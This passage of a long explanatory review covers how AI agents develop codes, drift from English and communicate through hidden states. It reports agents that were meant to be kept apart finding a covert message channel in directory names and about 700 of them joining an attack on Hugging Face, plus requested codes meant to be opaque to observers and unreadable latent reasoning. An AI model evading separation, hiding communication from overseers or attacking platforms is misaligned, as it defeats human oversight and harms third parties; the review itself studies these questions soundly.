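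The models communicated successfully about 70% of the time in the first round and 75% later, which was not a significant improvement, but their languages became significantly more structured. In the most structured of the 15 simulations, the ending "pepi" marked two objects and "pitite" marked three, and the models used these endings for combinations they had not seen. The language marked colour less well, since "ginupepi" meant two objects of a particular shape, whether they were blue, green or orange.

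Kouwenhoven and colleagues also passed languages through six chains of eight generations. As in the human chains, the languages quickly became easier to learn. But the words grew longer and more ambiguous, and the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%. Structure did not increase significantly by the main measure, even though the researchers always passed on the more structured of the two agents' languages. They suggest there was little pressure to keep words short because the whole vocabulary fitted easily in the prompt.

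These results fit Futrell and Hahn's view that limited memory shapes human language, but they are weak evidence for it. The models had learned from vast amounts of human text, which may explain their tendency towards structure. They also always chose the most probable next token, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues note can make a model repeat itself. This might explain some of the ambiguity. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with a more human-like outcome. Language models also passed a code down through generations, and the code changed from a separate signal for each object to a compositional system.

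### What else produces human-like structure?

Pressure to communicate accurately still does not seem to be enough to produce a system for expressing new meanings. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) had two neural networks tell each other how many objects there were, using either symbols or sketches. The networks communicated the numbers from training precisely, but had no system for expressing new ones, like the one people use to combine "twenty" and "three" into "twenty-three". When they met an unfamiliar number, networks using symbols typically reused the symbol for the highest number they had learned.

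Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, found that limiting agents to a small set of symbols tended to make them build words from smaller pieces. The agents also tended to fuse grammatical attributes into one piece, as human languages do. The English ending in "walks" marks person, number and tense. A compositional code therefore doesn't need a separate symbol for every attribute, and researchers who look only for separate symbols may underestimate how language-like a code is.

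Dividing up what the agents can see has an even stronger effect. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), four agents each saw a different part of a sequence of images and sent their own part of the message. Their codes were compositional in all 80 training runs, compared with 54% of runs when two agents shared the task. Control experiments indicated that the extra channel capacity did not explain the difference. However, because each agent had its own channel, the experimenters had already divided the message into parts, and the agents only had to give each part a consistent meaning.

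In most of these games, each agent either speaks or listens, so speakers never have to understand messages. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations in which every agent did both. The agents learned only from their own interactions, in which listeners also learned to imitate speakers. The populations developed shared codes, which were easier to learn when agents more often used the same symbol for the same scene. Each message was a single symbol, so the study covers agreement on words but not grammar.

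### Human limits and communication as such

Communication alone seems to explain only a small part of human language. Agents that need each other's information tend to develop shared conventions, and their signals make the distinctions the task requires. Both features appeared even in the experiments whose codes were otherwise least like language.

Agents develop short words for common meanings only when speaking takes effort or waiting takes time that matters to them. This is always true of people, but may not be true of machines. Compositionality also depends on limits, such as a small set of symbols, little memory or learning from an incomplete sample. None of these limits is unique to humans. Agents that must describe new situations, or explain their code to unfamiliar agents, have a practical reason to build messages from reusable parts.

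But machines can avoid the bottleneck that human languages pass through, because an engineer can copy a trained network, including every arbitrary signal it has learned, instead of making a new agent learn the code from examples. A fleet of identical agents could therefore keep a code that no newcomer could learn from a sample. Agents from different companies would be more likely to need a code with regular patterns. These are inferences from small experiments, many of them with simple networks and a few dozen objects, and they may not hold for agents that already know English.

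Human categories are harder to explain. People name beavers and telephones partly because they deal with them in many different ways, while Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents only had to tell two inputs apart. The researchers used different photographs of the same things to encourage more human-like concepts, but the agents still succeeded when the inputs were noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest keeping the agents' internal representations closer to what the agents perceive. Agents with a wider range of tasks might also need categories more like ours, though only for things that they and people use in similar ways.

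## Do AI agents that begin in English drift away from it?

Agents that already know English do not have to invent a code, but their English may still change. Language drift is a gradual shift in the form or meaning of the language agents use, away from how people use it. Drift can be obvious, as when grammar breaks down, or hard to notice, as when a group of agents begins to use an ordinary word in its own way.

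### Facebook's bargaining bots

The Facebook chatbots that produced the line about "everything else" in 2017 started out in recognisable English. Researchers at the company had collected several thousand written negotiations in which two people divided a small set of items. Each person knew what the items were worth to them but not to the other person. The bots first learned to imitate these conversations. Two bots then bargained with each other, and each earned points for the items it won.

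Those points depended on the deal, not on the wording. Suppose one bot happened to repeat a word while asking for several balls, and its partner gave up more of them. Training would make the first bot more likely to repeat words, and would also adjust how the partner responded to repetition. Conventions form by the same process in Lewis's signalling game, except that here the signals start out with English meanings. Once both bots respond to a new usage, an ungrammatical line earns as many points as a grammatical one.

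Andrea Baronchelli (2026), a professor of complexity science, describes the researchers' remedy in *Neuralese in plain English*. They let only one bot learn and kept the other, a model trained on human dialogue, fixed as a stand-in for a human listener. The fixed bot would never pick up a new usage, so the learner could do well only with sentences that already worked on its partner.

The Facebook researchers changed the training and carried on, because they wanted bots that could bargain with people and degraded English was no use for that. In the summer of 2017, several news outlets wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. Secrecy earned the bots no points, so the training gave them no incentive to hide anything from the researchers.

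### An alien patient and a shrinking vocabulary

The Facebook bots were small networks that had learned all their English from those negotiations. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on strong modern language models, which are trained on far more English, can still move away from it over repeated rounds of a demanding task. One of the researchers, Simon Kirby, had earlier studied how invented words change as people learn them from one another.

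GlossoGen is a platform for running such tasks in a closed environment. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by three of the researchers, describes the main one. A Veyru, an imaginary cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours, has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. The stranger with it knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and an expert doctor is available only by phone. The stranger has to report the symptoms and the effect of each treatment, and the doctor has to give instructions. The longer they take to communicate, the worse the patient gets. Agents also developed their own language under pressure in a game called Spot the Differences.

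According to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the agents developed a new code only when they were under pressure to communicate efficiently, had a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could agree on conventions, and ran on the most capable current models. Nobody told them to write in code, and they had no need to hide their messages.

The postmortem between rounds probably matters because it lets both agents change their language at the same time. Shortening a message is risky for one agent alone. If the doctor abbreviates an instruction and the stranger misunderstands it, the two lose more time than they saved. The time limit may also explain why these agents behaved so differently from the Llama 3 models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested. Those models faced no penalty for long words, and their words grew longer as they passed their languages on.

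*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the project, describes an instruction that began as a full English sentence. Several rounds later it had shrunk to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on.

Five characters can be enough to replace a sentence. A standard keyboard has about 95 printable characters, which can form about 7.7 billion different five-character strings, and the sender only has to pick out one instruction from those that make sense in the task. Both agents already know what the task is, so most of the original sentence gave the receiver no new information.

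According to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the agents' languages are incomprehensible to humans. They are also compositional, and the agents can form new words by regular rules. But they may still be encoded English rather than new languages. Doctors similarly write "1 tab PO BID" for "one tablet by mouth twice a day." Most people can't read that, but each part replaces an ordinary phrase. If each part of "@D8fB" also replaces a phrase from the agents' earlier messages, the code is still close to English in meaning, even though it looks very different.

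Compositionality doesn't show whether the code's meanings have moved away from English, because abbreviated English would be compositional too. Better evidence that they had would be a distinction in the code that the agents had not already drawn in English. The agents have little reason to develop one for this task, since a doctor and a stranger can discuss symptoms and treatments well in English if they have enough time.

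New agents could learn a code just by seeing it in use, including weaker models that could not have invented it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues regard this as a sign that language models could build up a culture over time, as people do, with groups achieving more than their weakest members could alone. A developer who tested a weaker model by itself and saw only plain English might therefore not learn how that model would write among stronger ones.

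### Codes on request

Another way to find out whether models can improve on English is to ask them to. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) did this with models that take in images as well as text. The models played a referential game in which the sender and receiver saw the same ten images in different orders. The images were flags, everyday photographs or computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

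Even when Carmeli and colleagues asked for ordinary language, some models made up a word if they were allowed only one. OpenAI's GPT-4o called photographs "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", whose meanings an English speaker could guess, but it also called a flag "blorple" and a scene of shapes "Zylo". It almost never invented words when it could use two or more. Another model, Qwen2-VL, never invented any.

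When the researchers told GPT-4o to develop a concise code, the code was more accurate than ordinary English on flags and photographs at every length they tried. With flag descriptions of about ten characters, the receiver was right 89% of the time using the code and 79% using English. Guessing would give 10%. But this advantage matters only if messages need to be short. When GPT-4o could use up to 100 words of ordinary English, its accuracy was 97% on flags and close to 100% on photographs.

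A receiver that had no information about the code scored about 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags, so it could still interpret most flag descriptions correctly by treating them as English. It scored 30 to 40 points lower on the scenes of shapes.

Carmeli and colleagues also asked senders for codes that an outside observer would not understand. In one version of this test, the receiver never saw the sender's code and had to invent its own from the same images. Two copies of GPT-4o still succeeded on 71% of flags and 60% of photographs, about 30 percentage points better than the best pairs of different models. Models with similar training seem to invent similar codes, so they may need less explicit agreement than models trained differently. But similar training can't be the whole explanation, because the best mixed pairs also did much better than chance. Some of the supposedly covert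 descriptions were probably guessable.

### English trained for right answers

Drift can also begin before a model talks to another agent. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) investigated a common complaint that AI-generated text has recently become harder to follow. They attribute the change to how developers now train language models.

A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so it picks up habits that make writing easier to read, such as keeping related words close together and often adding an optional "that" to avoid packing too much information into a few words. Developers then train the model on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, rewarding correct answers but not necessarily clear writing. A model can also handle only so much text at once, which favours packing more information into fewer tokens.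 Clark and colleagues suggest that this combination removes much of the pressure on models to write in a way people can understand.

The study looked for the effect in chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. It counted features that earlier research had linked to difficulty in reading, such as nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and lifeless subjects with verbs that usually need living ones (a function that "swallows" an error). It also measured stacks of three or more nouns, long distances between related words, rare word combinations and clauses that omit "that". Many of these features save tokens. For instance, "this bites" is shorter than "this causes an issue".

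Clark and colleagues compared the models' output with film subtitles, posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and student essays. All nine of the most capable models used inanimate subjects and rare word combinations more often than people did. Most also placed grammatically linked words further apart and stacked more nouns together, and in conversation they left out "that" more often.

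Film dialogue is not much like a conversation with an AI assistant, so the researchers also compared each sentence with a version that a program had translated from English to Japanese and back. This version had roughly the same meaning but more conventional wording. In most chats and coding sessions, the difficult features became rarer after translation, which suggests the models had chosen them when a plainer wording was available. But translation also removes much of the style from human writing, so this result doesn't show by itself that the models write differently from people.

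Comparing versions of Olmo, an openly published family of models, links the change more directly to training. The excess of difficult features grew from the version that had only learned to predict text, to one that had also learned to follow instructions, to one that had learned to reason through problems. However, newer models do not always write more difficult English. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, although the statistical intervals were clearly separate in only eight.

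Clark and colleagues also tested the proposed cause by training a language model with a penalty on length. The model learned to complete its task in fewer tokens by choosing the shorter of two ways to say the same thing, even where this made its language less like a person's. It then also favoured shorter forms in kinds of sentences that were not part of this training.

The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can produce less human-like English. The same pressure may have produced the odd style of commercial models, but this is still a conjecture, since those models go through many kinds of training and their developers may reward a terse style for other reasons. Clark and colleagues also speculate that long conversations make the problem worse. They noticed generally smaller effects in essays, which the models wrote from a single prompt, but essays differ from chats in many other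 ways.

So far this drift is modest. The sentences are tiring to read, but they are still English and differ from ordinary writing mainly in structure.

### Familiar words with local meanings

A reader can also misunderstand a transcript in simple English if the agents use its words in their own way. Researchers study how such usages become shared by using the naming game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced in 1995. In each round, two agents each propose a name for the same thing and learn whether their names match. They remember the result and may choose differently next time. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the game showed that agents can develop a shared vocabulary by meeting in pairs, without central coordination.

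Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes an experiment that he and Damon Centola ran with people in 2015. Pairs of participants named the same face and earned a reward if their names matched. They saw only their partner's choice, not the whole group's. In groups where anyone could meet anyone, one name spread until everybody used it. Where participants could meet only some of the others, several local names could persist.

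Ashery, Baronchelli and colleagues repeated the game with language models in 2025. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) gives the rules. In each round, two of the 24 agents were paired at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten. If the names matched, each agent gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five interactions.

The scoring shows why one name can take over. Let p be the chance that the next partner will use a particular name. An agent that chooses this name can expect

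100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 points

If all ten names are equally common, p is 0.1 and any choice loses 35 points on average. If half the population uses one name, choosing it gains 25 points on average. A name that gets a small lead by chance therefore becomes a better choice, which tends to increase its lead. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) points out that agents in a two-word version of the game have an incentive to agree with each partner but no explicit incentive to reach consensus across the whole population.

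The language models reliably settled on shared names. A group could also develop a bias that its members did not have individually. The university's own account, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* (City St George's), adds that small groups of agents that stuck firmly to another name could make everyone else switch.

The winning name may depend more on the model than on chance. In a study also described in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Flint and colleagues recorded how four models tended to choose between pairs of words, then simulated larger populations of agents with the same tendencies. Above a certain population size, every group that reached agreement under the same conditions chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. An outsider who could test the model might therefore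 be able to predict some of the vocabulary of a large enough population of identical agents. Smaller groups would be harder to predict, because early chance choices would matter more.

These experiments show how agents agree on a name. In later work, Baronchelli and colleagues examined what happens to the meanings of ordinary words. They had populations of ten agents play a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents built on the Qwen model gave the objects names like "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour.

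The researchers then ran the game with 20 new populations. Baronchelli reports that in the last 20 rounds, two agents used the same word for an object 63% of the time if they came from the same population and 16% of the time if they came from different ones.

The objects had no features, so an object in one population had no obvious counterpart in another. To calculate the second number, Baronchelli and colleagues therefore paired the objects in whatever way produced the most agreement. If two populations had used the same six words for different objects, this pairing would have hidden the difference, so the low score suggests that the populations mostly chose different words. Even within a population, agents disagreed more than a third of the time, so the conventions were far from complete.

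Someone who read "choose the red one" in the transcript would understand the sentence but not know which object it meant. The distance in meaning is still small, because "red" has become something like a nickname, and a reader who knew which object it referred to would understand the message completely.

In a more complicated example, agents in a simulated town used "clean null" for a claim that they had properly tested without finding an effect. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. To understand this result, a person would have to know which tests qualified as proper under the tool's rules. An English definition could explain that, but a dictionary would not contain it, and a reader who recognized the words might wrongly think they understood the result.

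### What happens without an experimenter's pressure?

Most of this drift occurred because researchers gave the agents a reason to drift. Facebook's bots earned points only for the deal, GlossoGen's agents lost time on long messages, and Carmeli and colleagues asked for codes directly. In the naming game, agents lost points unless they agreed. Knowing whether agents would talk to each other at all without instructions would help us judge how much they would change their language on their own.

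Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested this in 13 models. Each run had five agents, all copies of one model, working separately. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and scored points only for its own predictions. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same functions and each agent could test each function only eight times, so by sharing their observations they could have up to 40 per function.

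The instructions mentioned a shared message board and the tools for using it, but not who else might be there, and they did not ask the agents to communicate. Models that performed better when working alone generally posted more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna and three of the four Anthropic models posted none.

Only three models gained much from the board. Google's Argon 4 improved most, from an average score of 0.629 alone to 0.943 with the board, out of a possible 1. It posted about 29 messages per run, fewer than Astra, whose score rose by only about 0.10. The five models that Eichhorn and colleagues tested under varying conditions posted more when they had more functions in common, and least when they could make the most observations themselves. People also tend to rely on others more when learning alone is difficult.

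However, a message board in the instructions is a fairly strong hint to communicate, so Eichhorn and colleagues ran another test without one. A shared folder contained a note from a fictitious agent asking others to share their data. The instructions did not mention the folder, but some of the most capable agents still communicated through it. The experiment did not test whether their language would drift, but some agents evidently start conversations in which conventions could develop.

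In July 2026, agents developed shorthand and rules while coordinating their work outside any experiment on communication. OpenAI was evaluating agents that it meant to keep apart, but they discovered that they could leave each other messages in the directory names of a shared software store. According to Eichhorn and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Baronchelli reports that agents used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions involving shared resources. One agent coined RESETWATCH in a message about a reset, and another gave that name to a system that logged resets of their environment.

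These terms are close enough to English that a reader could guess roughly what most of them meant. They were also practical, since a short, fixed term is convenient when hundreds of agents share resources. But nobody had designed the task to produce them.

The start-up Emergence let eight small populations of agents interact in simulated worlds for up to 16 days. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that these agents, which ran on models including Claude, Gemini and Grok, began to use shorthand and give existing words new meanings. Fernández de Lis's *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026) reports that up to half of all messages in some worlds were indecipherable.

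Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. Baronchelli gives the example of "cold hands", which one group used to mean independent reviewers. In another group, "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against an agent. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, quotes an Anthropic agent's remark about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". This seems to describe a paper that improved each time an independent reviewer examined it. Downes also notes that agents used less slang when their group included different models, which fits the advantage Carmeli and colleagues found for pairs of the same model.

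As in 2017, some headlines overstated the evidence. Baronchelli stresses that nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. Some messages had become compressed, while others relied on shared metaphors or used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. Such jargon might be hard to understand because it has little meaning. Emergence ran each world only once, so it is hard to know how often the agents' language would change in these ways again.

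Agents can even develop a distinctive vocabulary by copying one another, with no gain in efficiency. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 1,201 usernames that agents had chosen on a wiki. Their task didn't specify what names to use, but they built names such as Sector61ScoutJan12 from only 256 pieces. If two in ten of the latest 30 names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers also used it. Older names had much less influence. A simple model, in which each newcomer copies pieces from recent names and occasionally adds a new one, reproduced the changes in which pieces were popular. The same model describes how the popularity of human first names changes.

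Copying of this kind could gradually move a group's vocabulary away from ordinary English, though in no particular direction. Baronchelli and colleagues traced newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and found that most stayed local. Those that did spread could last, as about half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first fortnight reappeared in April 2026 or later.

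The unprompted cases mostly involve new names, metaphors and clipped phrases made from English words. The more extreme code in GlossoGen developed under strong pressure to save time. This suggests that pressure to keep messages short causes much of the drift, although no single experiment has compared the same agents with and without each of these pressures over a long period.

Pressure to be brief also exists outside experiments, because developers pay for the computing time behind every token and long chains of reasoning are slow. *When LLMs Develop Languages* presents a method in which several models invent compact notations for reasoning, which people need not be able to read. The method keeps the notations that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens. A company that used it to cut costs would be applying much the same pressure as GlossoGen's researchers did in the dying alien scenario.

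## Can AI systems communicate without words?

Shorthand such as "@D8fB" is still text, which a language model writes token by token. A model that receives it gets none of the computation behind it. In latent communication, one model skips the text and passes some of its internal numbers directly to another.

### What a token leaves out

Suppose a model has read a question and is about to write the first word of its answer. Its hidden state might be a list of 4,096 numbers. The model turns this list into a probability for every possible token and picks one. It then looks up that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token as input, and uses it to start the next round of computation.

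If a language model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%, it may write "yes", just as it might if the probability of "yes" were 99%. The sender can still use its earlier computation, but a receiver that sees only the text cannot. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, lists the alternatives, their relative probabilities and the model's uncertainty among the things a token leaves out.

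A hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits if each number takes up 16 bits. A token chosen from 131,072 possibilities carries at most 17 bits, because 2^17 is 131,072. The hidden state is therefore about 3,900 times as large.

However, this ratio greatly overstates the advantage of sending hidden states. A text message can have many tokens, and 3,900 of them could in principle carry as many bits as the hidden state. Each number in the hidden state also takes up 16 bits of storage, much of which may hold nothing useful. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* that one hidden state of this size could replace at most about 377 tokens. For the model in question, with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, that is roughly 1.6 bits per number instead of 16. Even this estimate is theoretical and depends on an assumption about how hidden states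 represent concepts.

The tokens a model has read set a stricter limit, because the model calculates its hidden state from them. 500 tokens carry at most 8,500 bits, so a hidden state calculated from them can't contain more information than that about what the model has read, however many numbers it has. A second copy of the model could calculate the same hidden state from the same tokens, so sending it the hidden state instead would save it some work but give it no new information. The benefit is greater when the sender has read a long document and would otherwise send only a short summary, although it could also forward the document.

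### What models can send instead

The simplest latent message is an embedding. A 2023 method called CIPHER averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by probability. In the example above, the receiver would get a blend of "yes" and "no" with slightly more "yes". Liu considers embeddings the least informative option, since they do not include the model's intermediate computation. Hidden states do include it, because by the later layers the model has combined each token with its context.

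Many recent methods send the key-value (KV) cache. As a model reads, each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. In a process called attention, the model compares each later token with all the earlier keys to find the relevant ones, then draws information from the matching values. The cache stores these keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. If a second copy of the model receives this cache, it can continue as though it had read everything the first one read.

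These messages can be very large. A model with 36 layers might store 1,024 numbers per layer for each token's key and another 1,024 for its value. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes up about 147 kilobytes per token, or 147 megabytes for a thousand tokens. Sending that over a home network at 100 megabits per second would take about 12 seconds, while sending the text would take less than a millisecond. A cache is therefore more practical to share within a data centre than across the internet, unless the sender compresses it heavily.

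Compression may not reduce performance much. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) cites a study in which compressed caches matched or beat full ones on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). This is another sign that the size of a latent message is a poor guide to how useful it is.

### Joining two different models

Models arrange their internal numbers differently, so one model's cache is normally useless to another. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network called a fuser to translate between the models' caches. The sending model (the Sharer) and the receiving model (the Receiver) both read the same question.

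The fuser first matches the two models' tokens, because one model might split "unreadable" into three pieces and the other into two. It pairs each of the Receiver's tokens with the Sharer's token that covers most of the same letters. It then pairs the models' last layers, their second-to-last layers and so on, until the model with fewer layers has none left. For each pair of layers, the fuser combines the two caches and adds the result to the Receiver's own cache. A learned gate switches this addition on or off for each layer. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 examples and left both language models unchanged.

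They tested the method on four multiple-choice benchmarks, which covered science, general knowledge and knowledge in Chinese. The Receiver was a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. By itself, it answered an average of 37.0% of questions correctly. When an even smaller Qwen model acted as Sharer and wrote out an analysis of each question, the Receiver's average rose to 42.6%. With fused caches instead of text, the average was 48.0%. With two other Sharers, fused caches outperformed text by smaller margins of 4.2 and 3.1 percentage points.

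Fusing caches was also faster. On one benchmark, exchanging text took about 1.6 seconds per question, including the 1.3 seconds the Sharer spent writing its 80 tokens. Fusing caches took 0.45 seconds.

But the comparison with text is not quite fair, because the fuser was trained on half a million examples and the text exchange involved no training. When Fu and colleagues trained the Receiver alone on the same examples, it averaged 41.5%, close to the score for text. When they fused the Receiver's cache with that of an identical copy, the average was 46.4%. A copy contains no information that the Receiver lacks, so most of the 11-point improvement must have come from the training and the extra computation. Using a different model as the partner added only about 1.5 points.

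The Receiver also depended on its own cache. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a translation of the Sharer's, the average fell to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Both models had been given the question, so the Sharer's cache provided a second interpretation of it. These tests don't show how well a fuser could convey a fact that was new to the Receiver.

### Passing on a working memory

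Zou and colleagues avoided the translation problem by building their system, LatentMAS, from copies of a single model. In its main version, four agents work on a question in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Only the solver writes text, whereas in an ordinary system each agent would write text for the next one.

The planner reads the question and its instructions, then feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. This produces a new hidden state, and the planner repeats the process for a fixed number of steps, typically 40 to 80. It then passes its whole KV cache to the critic, which adds it to the front of its own cache and repeats the same process. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer.

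The system needs no training, but the hidden states from the model's last layer differ from the embeddings that the first layer normally receives. Zou and colleagues convert them using a matrix, which they calculate from the tables the model uses to read and write tokens.

Across nine benchmarks and models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the system was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single agent, 2.8% more accurate than the same four agents using text, and four times as fast as the text version. The accuracy gains over text were uneven. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the system scored 93.8% on school mathematics, against 92.3% for text, but did slightly worse than text on a set of science questions. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, it scored 56.7% against 53.3%, a difference of one problem.

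Much of the reasoning in the competition still took place in words. The four text agents together wrote about 39,000 tokens, and a single agent wrote about 13,000. The latent system, which replaced the first three agents' text with vectors, wrote about 9,000, nearly all of which must have come from the last agent, the solver.

### Reasoning in vectors

A single model can also feed its hidden states back into itself. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as a loop in which a model computes briefly, writes down intermediate thoughts, reads them and computes again. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) introduces a method called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought", which replaces the written words in this loop with hidden states called continuous thoughts.

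A model needs training to reason well in continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues started with examples of reasoning written in words. They replaced the first step of each example with continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained.

One of their tests used logic puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might state that Alex is a grimpus, a lempus, a sterpus and a zhorpus, and give many rules such as "every grimpus is a rorpus". The model then had to work out which of two further categories Alex belongs to. A model that reasons in words has to pick one chain of rules to follow, and may reach a dead end.

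To see what the continuous thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues interrupted the model and made it continue in words. After one continuous thought, it spread its probability over several next steps, with "lempus" the most likely at 33%. After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus" rather than "lempus". One vector had apparently held several options until the model could identify the best one. English can also list several options, but only one after another.

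Coconut solved 97.0% of these puzzles, while a model trained to reason in words solved 77.5% and used more than three times as many tokens. However, a model that went through the same staged training, but without continuous thoughts replacing the deleted steps, still solved 95.5%. On these puzzles, nearly all the benefit seems to have come from the training schedule.

The vectors made a clearer difference in school mathematics. The model solved 34.1% of the problems with continuous thoughts and 21.6% after the same training without them, but it solved 42.9% when it reasoned in words. All these experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes more recent experiments with Coconut on models of up to 4 billion parameters, still far smaller than leading commercial models.

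Human language was also essential to the training. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model to use continuous thoughts from the start, it solved only 14.4% of the mathematics problems, slightly fewer than a model that answered immediately. Although continuous thoughts are unlike language in form, when the researchers translated the first one in a problem back into tokens, it often corresponded to intermediate results that a person would have written down.

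### Does the receiver use the message?

A system that does better with latent messages may not be getting any information from them. Patients can improve after taking a pill with no active ingredient, so medical researchers compare drugs with placebos. Zhang and Emu ran a similar test on LatentMAS, replacing the latent message about a question with one of similar length that the sender had produced for a different question in the same benchmark.

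Latent messages raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems by 15 points. Messages about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3 points, so problem-specific content accounted for the other 6.7. For the 8-billion-parameter model, latent messages raised accuracy by 10 points and messages about the wrong problem raised it by 8.1. The remaining 1.9 points could easily have been chance.

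In school mathematics, the smaller model's score barely changed when it received latent messages, because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Messages about the wrong problem lowered its accuracy by 6.2 points, and messages about the right problem recovered 5.2 of those points. The model was evidently using the content, but mainly to make up for harm the messages had caused. It did no better with them than with a message it generated itself using the same amount of computation.

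Similar tests are starting to spread. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of replacement as a necessary check for models that refine a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right.

In November 2026, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, reported a more serious problem. The last agent in LatentMAS receives the earlier agents' instructions as well as their latent thoughts, because both are in the cache. Instructions to plan, criticise and refine might help even if no agent had carried them out. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the instructions and removed the latent thoughts. They also tried replacing the thoughts with zeros. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks:

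| What the last agent received | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| The question and all agents' instructions | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| The same, with latent thoughts | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| The same, with zeros in place of latent thoughts | 78.9% | 82.6% |
| The same, with text messages | 80.6% | 83.0% |

The instructions helped a little, and the latent thoughts did more harm than an equal number of zeros. Text was best for both models.

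The matrix that converts hidden states into inputs caused much of the larger model's drop in score. This model uses separate tables to read and write tokens, and the matrix converted between them badly. Without the matrix, the model's score rose to 81.5%, about the same as with instructions alone. The smaller model uses one table for both, so it did not have this problem, but its accuracy still fell from 79.5% with one latent step per agent to 64.3% with 80 steps.

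The latent thoughts also seemed to lose information over time. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a question's scientific subfield from the agents' hidden states. At first, latent thoughts were about as informative as the hidden states behind written text. Over 20 steps, the classifiers generally got better when the larger model's planner wrote text, but much worse when it used latent thoughts.

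These results conflict with those of Zou and colleagues, who found that accuracy generally rose up to about 40 to 80 steps. The gap is widest in programming. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Zou and colleagues reported 74.6% on one programming benchmark, but Yang and colleagues measured 26.5%, and many of the answers they got were not valid code. In school mathematics, the results differed by only 1.5 points. Zou and colleagues tuned their settings, while Yang and colleagues used 20 steps throughout, which might explain part of the difference. The single-agent scores also differ. On medical questions, the same model working alone scored 53.0% in one study and 75.3% in the other. This affects the comparison with teams, because a low single-agent score makes any team of agents look better.

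The claim that LatentMAS improves accuracy therefore looks doubtful, at least without careful tuning. Its speed advantage over text is better supported, since the first three agents take far fewer steps. Neither audit tested Cache-to-Cache, whose fuser is trained to produce output the Receiver can use. But the Cache-to-Cache result with an identical copy suggests that a gain in accuracy is not a good measure of how much information one model passed to another.

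### Practical limits

Two models from different families can't exchange caches until someone has trained a fuser to translate between them. Connecting every pair of ten models in both directions would take 90 fusers, and a new version of one model could mean replacing 18 of them. Fu and colleagues say that finding a more efficient way to connect many models is an open problem. Liu points out that latent communication requires access to the internals of both models. Such access is routine for models published in full, but companies that sell access to a model usually let customers exchange only text, images and similar data with it.

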